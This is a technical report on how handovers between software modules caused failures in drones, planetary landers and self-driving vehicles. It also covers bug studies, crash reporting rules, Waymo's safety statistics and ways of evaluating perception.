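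Amazon drones crashed after faulty lidar readings indicated that they had landed, so the flight software stopped the propellers, according to NTSB documents cited in *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg account that appeared in Claims Journal. A software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention rain. Bloomberg described light rain at the range, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the agency's final report found no rain in the area that day. If so, either something else disrupted the lidars of two drones within four minutes,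 or the update produced the false altitude regardless of the weather. Both explanations are consistent with the NTSB's finding about the update.

Amazon paused its delivery flights in January 2025 and said that the crashes were not the "primary reason". One reason it gave was that dust could interfere with the MK30's altitude sensor and, in rare cases, make its readings inaccurate (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Dust, like a faulty update, could therefore give the flight software a wrong altitude. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems that March.

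The earlier model, the MK27, also detected landings with two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the navigation system confirmed a safe landing if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading at 217 feet would not stop the propellers, because both switches would still be extended.

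Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and Bloomberg could not establish why. One source suggested that the company no longer needed them because its drones would no longer land in customers' gardens. The MK30 instead drops packages from about 13 feet up.

Amazon rejects the claim that the switches would have mattered. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that its reporting was misleading and it was irresponsible to assume a different system would have prevented a past accident. The company also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

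Amazon has a point, because the description of the vote comes from a single anonymous source, and outsiders cannot check how the old rule would behave in the new drone. But if the source described it correctly, the switches would have blocked this error. Amazon's repair is consistent with that account. The company told Bloomberg that it had used multiple sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could not cause an accident, which suggests that one errant reading was enough in December.

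The crashes were partly a perception failure, since the altitude estimate was wrong. The handover from perception to decision also contributed, because the shutdown logic used that estimate as proof of a landing. Cruise's software had a similar weakness, since one wrong label for the point of impact was enough to start a pullover.

### A true altitude that the software rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japan time, because the lander's software discarded correct altimeter readings.

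The lander estimated its altitude in two ways. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. The software also used an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation, to calculate how far the lander had moved since its last known position. SpaceNews reports that the two altitudes converged early in the landing. The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, its planned landing site. The ground below dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

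According to ispace (2023), the software attributed the gap between the measured and the estimated altitude to a faulty sensor and from then on blocked the sensor's data. A filter of this kind compares each new measurement with the current estimate and discards the measurement if the difference exceeds a limit. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 1 km, the estimate is 4 km and the rangefinder reads 7 km. The difference is 3 km, so the software discards the reading. The discarded reading can't correct the estimate, so the next difference is just as large and the software discards that reading too. The filter handles a brief spike from a faulty sensor well, but a real cliff creates a permanent difference, so the filter discards every later reading.

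The rangefinder altitude and the IMU-based altitude also measured different things. A rangefinder gives the height above the ground directly below. An IMU cannot sense the ground, so an altitude based on it is a height above a ground level assumed beforehand. This difference has no effect over a flat plain, but over a crater rim both altitudes can be correct by their own definitions and still disagree by 3 km.

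By the scheduled landing time, the software's estimate of the altitude was zero, but the lander was still about 5 km up. The rim accounts for only about 3 km of that error, and drift in the uncorrected inertial estimate may explain some of the rest. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* recounts that the lander kept descending at less than 1 metre per second, a sensible speed just above the surface. At that rate, the remaining 5 km would have taken more than 80 minutes. The fuel ran out long before that, and the lander fell. An object falling from 5 km in lunar gravity hits the surface at more than 120 metres per second.

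Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That was a reasonable worry. Michigan Public (2025) reports that when the company's second lander crashed in June 2025, a preliminary analysis indicated that its laser altitude system had not worked as planned and that the lander had descended too fast. Company officials said it was too soon to know whether the same problem had caused both missions to fail.

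The filter wrongly treated any large disagreement as evidence against the rangefinder. A reading that jumps once and then changes smoothly, in step with the lander's descent, looks more like a cliff than a broken laser. The rangefinder had also agreed with the IMU until the lander reached the rim.

The simulations did not expose the problem because ispace had changed the landing site from Lacus Somniorum, a flat plain, to Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles (80 km) wide. Deccan Herald reports that ispace made the change after finalizing the design in early 2021, and that the change most likely contributed to the crash. Digital Trends adds that ispace thought the new site would interest scientists more, but did not adequately account for the terrain along the new route in its preparations.

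The filter would have performed perfectly in simulations over flat ground. The measured altitude would have stayed close to the estimate unless a tester simulated a broken rangefinder, and the filter would then have been right to reject the readings. Engineers who looked only at these results would have had good reason to trust the filter. Changing the site made the assumption behind the filter false, even though its code stayed the same.

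### An altitude below the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars on 19 October 2016. The evidence is unusually good because the lander transmitted data throughout its descent and ESA set up an inquiry board with outside members, including a NASA engineer. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the board's findings and a timeline of the descent.

Schiaparelli opened its parachute at 14:45:23 (UTC) and began to swing. Its IMU then measured a faster rotation than the designers had expected and saturated (reached the top of its range). The IMU correctly flagged this. A saturated reading means the true rate is at or above the limit, but the software treated the limit as the exact rate. It also kept adding up rotation in one direction while the lander was swinging back and forth. The estimated attitude (the lander's orientation) ended up wrong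 by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that Schiaparelli was almost upside down.

The swinging soon died away, but the error stayed in the estimate. At 14:46:19 the radar altimeter switched on and gave correct distances to the ground. To turn a distance *d* along the lander's axis into an altitude *h*, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated tilt *θ*:

*h* = *d* cos *θ*

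The cosine of the tilt angle is close to 1 when the lander is upright but about −0.97 at a tilt of 165 degrees, which turns a correct radar distance of 5,000 metres into an altitude of −4,830 metres. The software did not check whether an altitude made sense, even when it was far below the ground.

The lander's software checked whether the radar and the IMU agreed, and that check failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. That was true, but it was not evidence that the calculated altitude was correct. The disagreement came from an error in the attitude estimate, not from the radar, and the software treated that estimate as correct.

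The negative altitude estimate satisfied the condition for the next stage, and the lander released its parachute and back shell at 14:46:49. Two seconds later it fired its thrusters. The rule for switching them off used the lander's estimated energy per kilogram, *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is the strength of gravity (about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars), *h* the altitude and *v* the speed. With an estimated altitude of −3,600 metres and a speed of, say, 100 metres per second, the first term is about −13,000 joules and the second is 5,000. The total is far below zero, the value for a lander at rest on the surface, so the thrusters stopped as soon as the control logic allowed.

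ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the Mars lander's thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and that the lander activated the systems meant for use on the ground. It was actually at an altitude of about 3.7 km. It fell for 34 seconds and hit Mars at roughly 150 metres per second (540 km/h).

The inquiry examined whether the IMU had malfunctioned. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the unit saturated because the lander rotated faster than predicted, so its reading at the limit reflected real motion. The duration of the saturation flag was a separate problem. According to West East Space, which reproduces the inquiry's four root causes, nobody had noted the flag's duration when accepting the hardware, and the team believed it to be 15 milliseconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*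 (2016) put the saturation at about one second.

That difference is large enough to explain the crash. If the error built up to 165 degrees in one second, it would have reached only about 2.5 degrees in 15 milliseconds, and a tilt error that small changes the calculated altitude by about a tenth of one percent. The flag had an agreed meaning on both sides of the interface, but the way the software handled it was safe only for a limited time, and nobody had checked that limit.

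The other root causes were an overly optimistic model of the parachute's motion and a weak approach to handling faults, and the tests were similarly optimistic. The simulated parachute did not move sideways as it inflated. On the test bench, engineers used an IMU to check its electrical connections, but they could not feed it the motion of a descent and let the navigation software respond. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said that if the saturation had not occurred and the landing had succeeded, the agency would probably not have found the other weak spots.

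### Correct pictures with the wrong times

The Ingenuity helicopter had a milder problem on Mars during its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, gives a first-hand explanation.

Ingenuity also used an IMU to estimate its position, speed and attitude, and its control system responded to the estimate 500 times a second. Because small errors in such an estimate add up, a downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second to correct it. For each picture, the navigation software performed three steps:

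1. It read the timestamp to determine when the camera had taken the picture.
2. It predicted where rocks, sand ripples and other features should appear at that moment.
3. It compared the prediction with the picture and used the difference to correct the estimate.

About 54 seconds into the helicopter's flight, one picture went missing, and every later picture arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The later pictures were intact, but the software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment, so it kept correcting for errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees.

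Grip does not give the size of the timing error, but suppose it was one frame, a thirtieth of a second. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, the helicopter moves 13 centimetres in that time, which is a small error if it stays constant, but tilting makes it vary. If the helicopter rotates at 30 degrees a second, it tilts one degree in one frame, which shifts its view of the ground by about 17 centimetres from a height of 10 metres. A false correction tilts the helicopter, which increases the mismatch in the next picture.

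Ingenuity landed safely about 5 metres from its target. Grip credits the stability margin in its control system, which the team had designed to tolerate large errors, including timing errors. The team had also designed the helicopter to stop using the camera in the final part of the descent, to keep its estimate smooth near the ground. Once the wrongly timed pictures no longer affected the estimate, the oscillation stopped and the helicopter levelled out.

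Ignoring a working sensor helped Ingenuity but contributed to the crash of ispace's lander. Much of the difference probably came from how long the software had to work without the sensor. An inertial estimate can stay accurate enough for the last few seconds of a flight, especially when the camera and altimeter have just helped establish the height of the ground, but it cannot detect that the lander has moved over a crater floor 3 km lower.

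### A steering command from minutes earlier

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving truck from the American company TuSimple hit a concrete barrier on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona. The people on board to supervise the truck had just switched on the automated driving system when it steered sharply left across a lane and into the barrier. The safety driver took over the steering in time to limit the damage to a scrape, and nobody was injured.

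In its report of the crash, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, TuSimple said that the system was not functional at that moment because its computer unit had not been initialized. The company added that nobody should have tried to activate it. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing what it described as an internal TuSimple report, wrote that somebody in the cab had not properly rebooted the system, which then executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that it should have erased.

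The two accounts are consistent, since a computer that has not started afresh may still hold old commands. The evidence for the failed start-up is stronger because it comes from the company's report, while the evidence for the command's age is the newspaper's description of an internal document.

At 65 mph, a truck covers about 2.7 miles (4.4 km) in two and a half minutes. A command to steer left may well have been correct for the road when the software issued it, but the truck was far past that place by the time it carried out the command.

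TuSimple blamed two operators, saying in a statement quoted by CDLLife that they had switched the autonomous mode back on "without completing all of the steps necessary to safely reengage". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disputed this, according to Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues*, and said that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. The system could reject commands more than a couple of hundredths of a second old, or stay disengaged when it was not working properly. They also suggested that it should not permit such a sharp turn at motorway speed. At 65 mph, a limit of two hundredths of a second would let the truck travel at most about 60 centimetres between a command and its execution.

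The researchers have the better argument. The operators made a mistake, but it became dangerous only because the system could still turn the wheel when it was not ready to drive. TuSimple's remedy supports this view, because the company added automated checks to all its trucks as well as grounding the fleet for a review. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later said the computer and the driver shared responsibility.

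TuSimple (2023) announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, had closed its investigation without a penalty and that NHTSA had not opened one. The lack of a penalty does not mean that regulators found the company's software to be sound.

### When should software distrust a reading?

Of the five cases, only Amazon's clearly began with a bad reading. Schiaparelli's began with a reading at the sensor's limit, which was properly flagged, and its radar was accurate. The laser on ispace's lander and the pictures from Ingenuity's camera were also accurate, and TuSimple's old command may have been correct when the software issued it. More accurate sensors might have saved Amazon's drones, but they would not have helped ispace, because its software would have rejected even a perfect altitude reading.

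Preventing the MK30 and ispace crashes would have required opposite rules. If the drones' false altitude appeared suddenly, a filter like ispace's would probably have discarded it, since a drone can't drop from 217 feet to the ground in an instant. If ispace's software had accepted its altimeter's readings as readily as Amazon's did, it would have registered the crater floor correctly. A general policy of trusting sensors more, or less, would therefore have prevented one kind of crash while allowing the other.

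All five systems treated an estimate as a fact, but the harm depended largely on whether they could reverse the action. Ingenuity's control system could revise its last adjustment two milliseconds later, and the helicopter survived. Schiaparelli could not reattach its parachute, and ispace's lander could not recover the fuel it had burned. The drones had less than four seconds to restart their propellers, and their software had just calculated that they were on the ground. TuSimple's safety driver could turn the wheel back, but not before the truck reached the barrier.

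It seems reasonable to require more evidence before software takes an action it cannot undo, and timestamps, validity flags and votes among sensors can supply it. If a delivery drone's software waits for a second sensor to confirm a landing, the propellers run for only a few more seconds on the ground, which wastes some battery and poses a small risk to anyone nearby.

A lander has less freedom to wait for its data sources to agree. If Schiaparelli had kept its parachute until they did, it might have hit the ground still attached to it, and a lander that hovers while its software resolves a disagreement uses up the fuel it needs to land. Designers have to decide beforehand which source the software should reject first. Schiaparelli's designers rightly chose to keep the radar data, but they gave the software no way to reject the attitude estimate.

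## How common are interface failures, and what does the public record leave out?

The accidents described so far were chosen because they involved a faulty handover, so they show that interface failures happen but not how often. Studies of software bugs and databases of crashes cover far more events, but the bug studies seldom record whether anyone was harmed, and the crash databases seldom record which module failed.

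### What bug studies count

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs that developers had fixed in Apollo and Autoware by mid-2019. They found the bugs by searching accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "defect". Two authors independently labelled each change with a cause, a symptom and a component. Planning had the most bugs (135), followed by perception (83). Five of the 499 bugs (1 percent) came from misuse of an internal interface, and only one of those had a symptom that clearly affected driving.

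That 1 percent is probably too low for interface failures as defined here, because the category covers programming mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order. A bug that made a planner rely too heavily on a well-formed message would more likely count as an incorrect algorithm, the largest category, with 139 bugs.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,331 fixes in the same two systems up to November 2023, again with two people labelling each one. About 6.5 percent of the fixes concerned how modules work together (12.4 percent in Apollo and 4.6 percent in Autoware). Another 13.6 percent corrected the flow of data, which can include data passed between functions inside one module.

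The sample contains only fixes that changed a single file, so it probably misses many repairs that altered both the sender and the receiver. It may still include some bugs that cross modules. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often span several components even when the fix is in one file.

The study's category labels can also hide interface failures. One Autoware function was supposed to delete signal data from the car's own perception once the data were too old. Instead, it deleted data from an external source and kept the old perception data. A module that keeps using outdated input is a clear interface problem, but in the study this repair is classified under "environmental adaptability".

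The share is much higher in robot software, largely because the definition is broader and includes faulty exchanges with hardware and mistakes in handling the robot's surroundings. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, searched 1,402 bug reports from ten projects for keywords such as "topic" and "callback", then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 364 interaction bugs, or 26 percent of the reports, and analysed a random sample of 121. About two thirds of the sample arose between software components, which suggests that such bugs make up roughly 18 percent of all the reports. Only 17 of the 121 involved data that broke the agreed format or that the receiver misinterpreted, which suggests about 4 percent of all the reports.

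Most of these bugs also differ from the failures behind the accidents. If two modules use different names for the same data channel, no data arrive, and a developer will probably notice on the first run. In the Tempe accident, the data arrived in a valid format, but the system still acted on them incorrectly.

The highest figure comes from a study of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that 31 percent of the 235 bugs in that study concerned the interface with different car models, which connects the software to the vehicle rather than perception to planning. The range from 1 to 31 percent therefore reflects different definitions at least as much as differences in quality.

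Wang, Li and colleagues studied the open-source drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). Their *UAV bugs dataset and taxonomy* (2021) contains 569 bugs, 168 of them specific to drones. One of the study's eight categories covers mismatches between hardware and software, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), but none corresponds to handovers between modules in general.

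Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for unreported flaws in the same two autopilots. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, they used AI agents to trace commands through the code, identify possible flaws and test them in simulation. They then checked the results by hand and confirmed 105 previously unknown logic flaws.

One interface failure in the PX4 autopilot software occurs when an operator changes the altitude of the drone's home position mid-flight. Suppose a waypoint lies 50 metres above a home altitude of 100 metres, and the operator changes the home altitude to 120 metres. The drone keeps flying to its old target at 150 metres, but the software now checks for arrival at 170 metres. It never detects an arrival, so the drone circles indefinitely. Each calculation is reasonable by itself, but the two use different home altitudes.

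These counts are not accident rates, because a bug counts once whether it appears on every trip or once in ten years, and the studies do not record how far the vehicles drove. Of Garcia and colleagues' 499 bugs, 81 caused errors in building or installing the software and 49 were errors in documentation. Developers had explicitly linked only five to safety or security, though Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs were probably dangerous too. *Txt2Sce* (2025) describes a mismatch between two Autoware planners and a coordination flaw between planning and control. In both cases the car failed to set off, which is rarely dangerous.

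Bug studies can also miss dangerous designs. Uber's one-second hold on braking worked as its engineers intended, so it might never have appeared in a list of bugs.

### What crash reports leave out

The main US source is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025. It requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. They have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a collision with a vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, generally when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the automated vehicle struck something.

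Under the order, a crash requires a physical impact, so a Waymo that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone does not count. The order lists fields for injuries, damage, the vehicle's movement before the crash and the software version, among others. None of these records which module or handover failed. A company could explain that in the written narrative, but it may claim parts of the narrative as confidential. It may also claim confidentiality for the software version, which outsiders would need to link a group of crashes to a particular release.

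The deadline makes a full explanation unlikely anyway. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that a report takes about two hours to prepare, while Exponent needed more than two months to analyse the Cruise crash. Companies must update a five-day report if they learn something materially new, but NHTSA expects updates for only about 4 percent of these reports on automated vehicles.

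NHTSA has declined requests to require reports of near misses and total mileage, or independent verification of the reports, mainly because of the extra work and delay. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it can request details when it investigates. That is a reasonable way to find defects quickly, but the details it receives often stay confidential, so the public has no count of the defects' causes.

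California's reports have sometimes covered events without a collision. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed reports for 2014 to 2017, when companies recorded 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which the automation stopped driving or a human took over. That is about 127 disengagements for every accident, which gives researchers far more events to study. But driverless cars have no safety driver, so they cannot supply evidence from safety-driver takeovers.

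Official findings on drone accidents can be just as brief. For example, the NTSB's statement of probable cause for Amazon's MK30 crash does not explain why one wrong altitude was enough to stop the propellers, which is the question that matters for the interface.

### Robots in warehouses, factories and on pavements

The evidence is thinnest for ground robots. None of the accidents reconstructed here involves a warehouse, factory or delivery robot, but this does not show that such accidents are rare or that investigators have never published a report on one. NHTSA's order would not cover most of these accidents because it applies to motor vehicles on public roads, though it does cover some companies that make delivery vehicles for road use.

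Bug reports describe some software failures that could cause accidents. In one case cited in Chen and colleagues' robot study, a request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle. In another, motion-planning software for robot arms did not add the shapes needed for collision detection to its model of the scene, so an arm could hit obstacles. These reports show that robot software can fail at a handover between modules, but they don't count injuries, and many of the affected robots may never have worked near people.

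### How can a fleet be safer than human drivers and still have a defect?

The latest comparison comes from Waymo itself, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 percent lower.

Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

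The method follows earlier peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo acknowledges several limits. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and its human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The human rates also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones.

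The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted 64 driverless crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

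This method relies on judgement, but the overall result is fairly robust. Even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 36 percent lower. The results for single cities are less certain. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. IIHS also criticises the data because companies need not publish their mileage. Only Waymo does, so its competitors' rates cannot be calculated.

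Waymo's figures set a rough upper limit on how often interface failures in its fleet injure people. Even if every injury crash in the comparison came from an interface failure, the rate would be one per 1.5 million miles. The true rate is probably much lower, since other drivers cause some of these crashes. But the comparison counts only crashes in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, so the limit leaves out crashes that a Waymo helped cause without making contact.

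A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious defect. Suppose one faulty handover between modules causes an injury crash every 20 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, it would cause about 14 such crashes. Adding these to Waymo's present total would lower its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers only from 82 to 81 percent.

The Cruise defect was of this kind. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a crash with serious injuries or a death about once every 4.8 million miles. Cruise estimated that its defect would cause a serious collision at most once every 10 million miles. A fleet whose only serious crashes came from that defect would therefore look at least twice as safe as human drivers.

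Waymo's school bus problem did not affect its crash rate, because the cars hit nobody. Driving near children who are boarding a bus makes up a tiny part of a robotaxi's mileage, so an average over all driving is almost useless for measuring the danger to them. Although a good overall record strongly supports letting a fleet keep operating, it is only a weak reason to leave a known defect in place.

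### Which failures become public?

Severe cases are much more likely to be investigated thoroughly. Investigators documented the Uber and Cruise crashes in detail because each killed or badly injured someone. A collision that only dents a fender may get a paragraph in a recall report, and a near miss may leave no public record. The school bus cases are an exception, largely because Austin's buses had cameras. The known cases therefore overrepresent severe or visible failures and probably underrepresent overcautious ones, such as a car stopping for an object that isn't there.

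Manufacturers wrote most of the explanations of the less severe cases, and they have a reason to describe a defect narrowly, because a broader description could require a broader repair. Recall counts are also a poor measure of a company's safety. Waymo appears often partly because it has a large fleet, and perhaps because it is more willing to file a recall than a company that fixes its software quietly.

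Redactions remove much of the evidence needed to identify an interface failure, such as what one module sent and how the next one used it. Without it, a case such as Waymo's collisions with gates and chains remains unclassified, even if an interface failure caused it. Redactions therefore probably make interface failures look rarer than they are.

Hindsight makes interface failures seem more common than they are. Every decision in a modular system depends on data from another module, so after a crash investigators can nearly always find a handover that could have prevented it had it gone differently. Judging how dangerous a type of handover is also requires knowing how often it causes no harm. On earlier trips along the Tempe route, the software in Uber's test cars presumably changed the labels of many other objects. Uber has not published how often that happened, or how often the car then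 passed the object safely.

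## Why can every module pass its tests while the whole system fails?

Engineers usually test a detector by comparing its output with labelled recordings, and a planner by giving it a traffic scene and examining the path it chooses. Both modules can pass these tests and the car can still crash, because neither test checks whether this detector's output is good enough for this planner.

### The step that neither test covers

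Computer scientists describe the gap between working modules and a working system with assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves things about a large system from facts about its parts. Each module gets a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines the assumption as how the module's environment should behave, and the guarantee as what the module must ensure whenever the environment behaves that way.

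Suppose perception's assumption *A*₁ is dry weather, and its guarantee *G*₁ is that it detects any pedestrian within 60 metres in 99 percent of frames. The planner has its own assumption *A*₂, that no pedestrian within 60 metres goes undetected for more than three frames in a row. The argument that the car is safe in dry weather needs all of these statements:

- ***A*₁ implies *G*₁.** Perception's tests check this.
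- ***G*₁ implies *A*₂.** No module test checks this.
- ***A*₂ implies safe driving.** The planner's tests check this.

Here the perception module's guarantee, *G*₁, does not imply the decision module's assumption, *A*₂, because a detector can miss ten frames in a row and still detect objects in 99 percent of frames over a longer drive. Uber's system at Tempe delayed braking for one second, which similarly relied on early warnings that perception did not guarantee. A software update can also create such a mismatch, as Waymo's new prediction method apparently did around school buses.

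Proving that one module meets another's assumptions is difficult. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge of compositional verification. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's motion, which established techniques can analyse, from the sensor and neural network, which are hard to analyse precisely. Engineers may therefore know what the planner requires from perception but be unable to prove that perception provides it.

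A car's modules also depend on each other in a loop, which complicates the logic. Perception can guarantee detection at 60 metres only if the planner keeps the car out of places where a lorry blocks the view, and the planner is safe only if perception meets that guarantee. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the simplest rule for combining two components does not support circular reasoning. An argument that proceeds moment by moment can handle the loop, but someone must then show that the car never leaves the situations that both contracts cover.

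### Two detectors with the same score

Two detectors can get the same score on a test that counts detected frames, yet differ in how long they miss a pedestrian at a time. If each runs at ten frames a second and detects the pedestrian in 99 percent of frames, it misses ten of the 1,000 frames in 100 seconds. One detector might miss ten single frames scattered over the drive, and a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 1.5 metres during each miss. If the other missed ten frames in a row, the car would travel 15 metres before the pedestrian was detected again.

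If the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead just as the blind second begins, only 15 metres remain when the detector recovers. Stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), so the car then has to make an emergency stop at 7.5 metres per second squared, instead of the 3.75 needed over the full 30 metres.

The difference is in how the errors correlate. If every frame had an independent 1 percent chance of a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, and a car would have such a gap about once in 300 billion years, whereas the detector with the blind second has one every 100 seconds. Real errors probably tend to cluster too, because whatever hides an object in one frame, such as glare or a passing van, is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

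Which detector is better also depends on the next module, so testing the detector alone can't settle the question. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, used a tracker that passed an object to the planner only after following it for four consecutive frames. If such a tracker restarts its count after every miss, each scattered miss hides the pedestrian from the planner for four frames. The ten misses then hide the pedestrian for 40 frames in total, against 13 for the blind second, though the longest gap is still shorter, at 0.4 seconds against 1.3. A planner that handles flickering objects badly might do worse with the scattered misses, while one that needs steady warning might do worse with the blind second.

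### Which mistakes change the plan?

Most objects around a car don't affect what it should do next, but standard detection and tracking scores treat all errors equally, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaching a junction fails to detect one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a score designed to reflect danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The paper constructed this example to show the difference, and acknowledges that ordinary performance and safety agree in most scenarios.

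Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring a detector by its effect on a planner. They run the same planner twice on a recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, the planner gives a probability for every place where the car might be at each moment of roughly the next four seconds. Their metric, PKL, adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

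PKL = Σₜ *D*( *p*(*x*ₜ | true objects) ‖ *p*(*x*ₜ | detected objects) )

Here *x*ₜ is the car's position at time *t*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the detection errors leave the plan unchanged.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They deleted five vehicles at a time from the detections. When the missing vehicles were closer or faster, PKL became much worse, while the dataset's own detection score hardly changed. They then picked 75 scenes in which the two metrics ranked a pair of error sets in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. In 79 percent of 730 responses, the workers chose the set that PKL ranked as worse.

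The survey measures intuition rather than crashes, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. The error it scored as worst in one leading detector was a phantom object just ahead, which made the planner expect to stop, although a needless stop is usually much less harmful than a collision.

Schreier and colleagues tested whether such metrics predict how well a system drives. They trained eight types of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and ran all 16 versions with the same driving software in the CARLA simulator. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The table gives the correlation between each offline score and the driving results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

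| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision, the usual detection score | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between the planner's paths with true and detected objects | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the ends of those paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The planner-based measures did worse than the ordinary scores they were meant to improve on. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself, but their result is a good reason not to assume that involving a planner makes a metric better at predicting driving. When they simply gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to about 0.96.

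Another drawback of planner-based scores is that they change with the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing them only if they come from the same planner. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) avoids the problem by using simple geometric rules about the detected boxes, and checks its score against collision rates in simulation. Even a score that weights danger correctly measures only perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* cautions that its own score cannot guarantee a safe system, because prediction and planning matter equally.

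### Planners that train on perfect input

Planner tests often leave out perception errors. The benchmark nuPlan, which draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, gives planners the true position of every object, with no missed detections or map errors (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). A planner does well on this input if it brakes at once for every new object. With a real detector, it would also brake for every false detection, and engineers might then delay its braking, as Uber did.

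*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much error a chain of modules can tolerate. The study took 100 simulated drives that the open-source driving system Pylot had completed normally and added random noise to the output of one module at a time.

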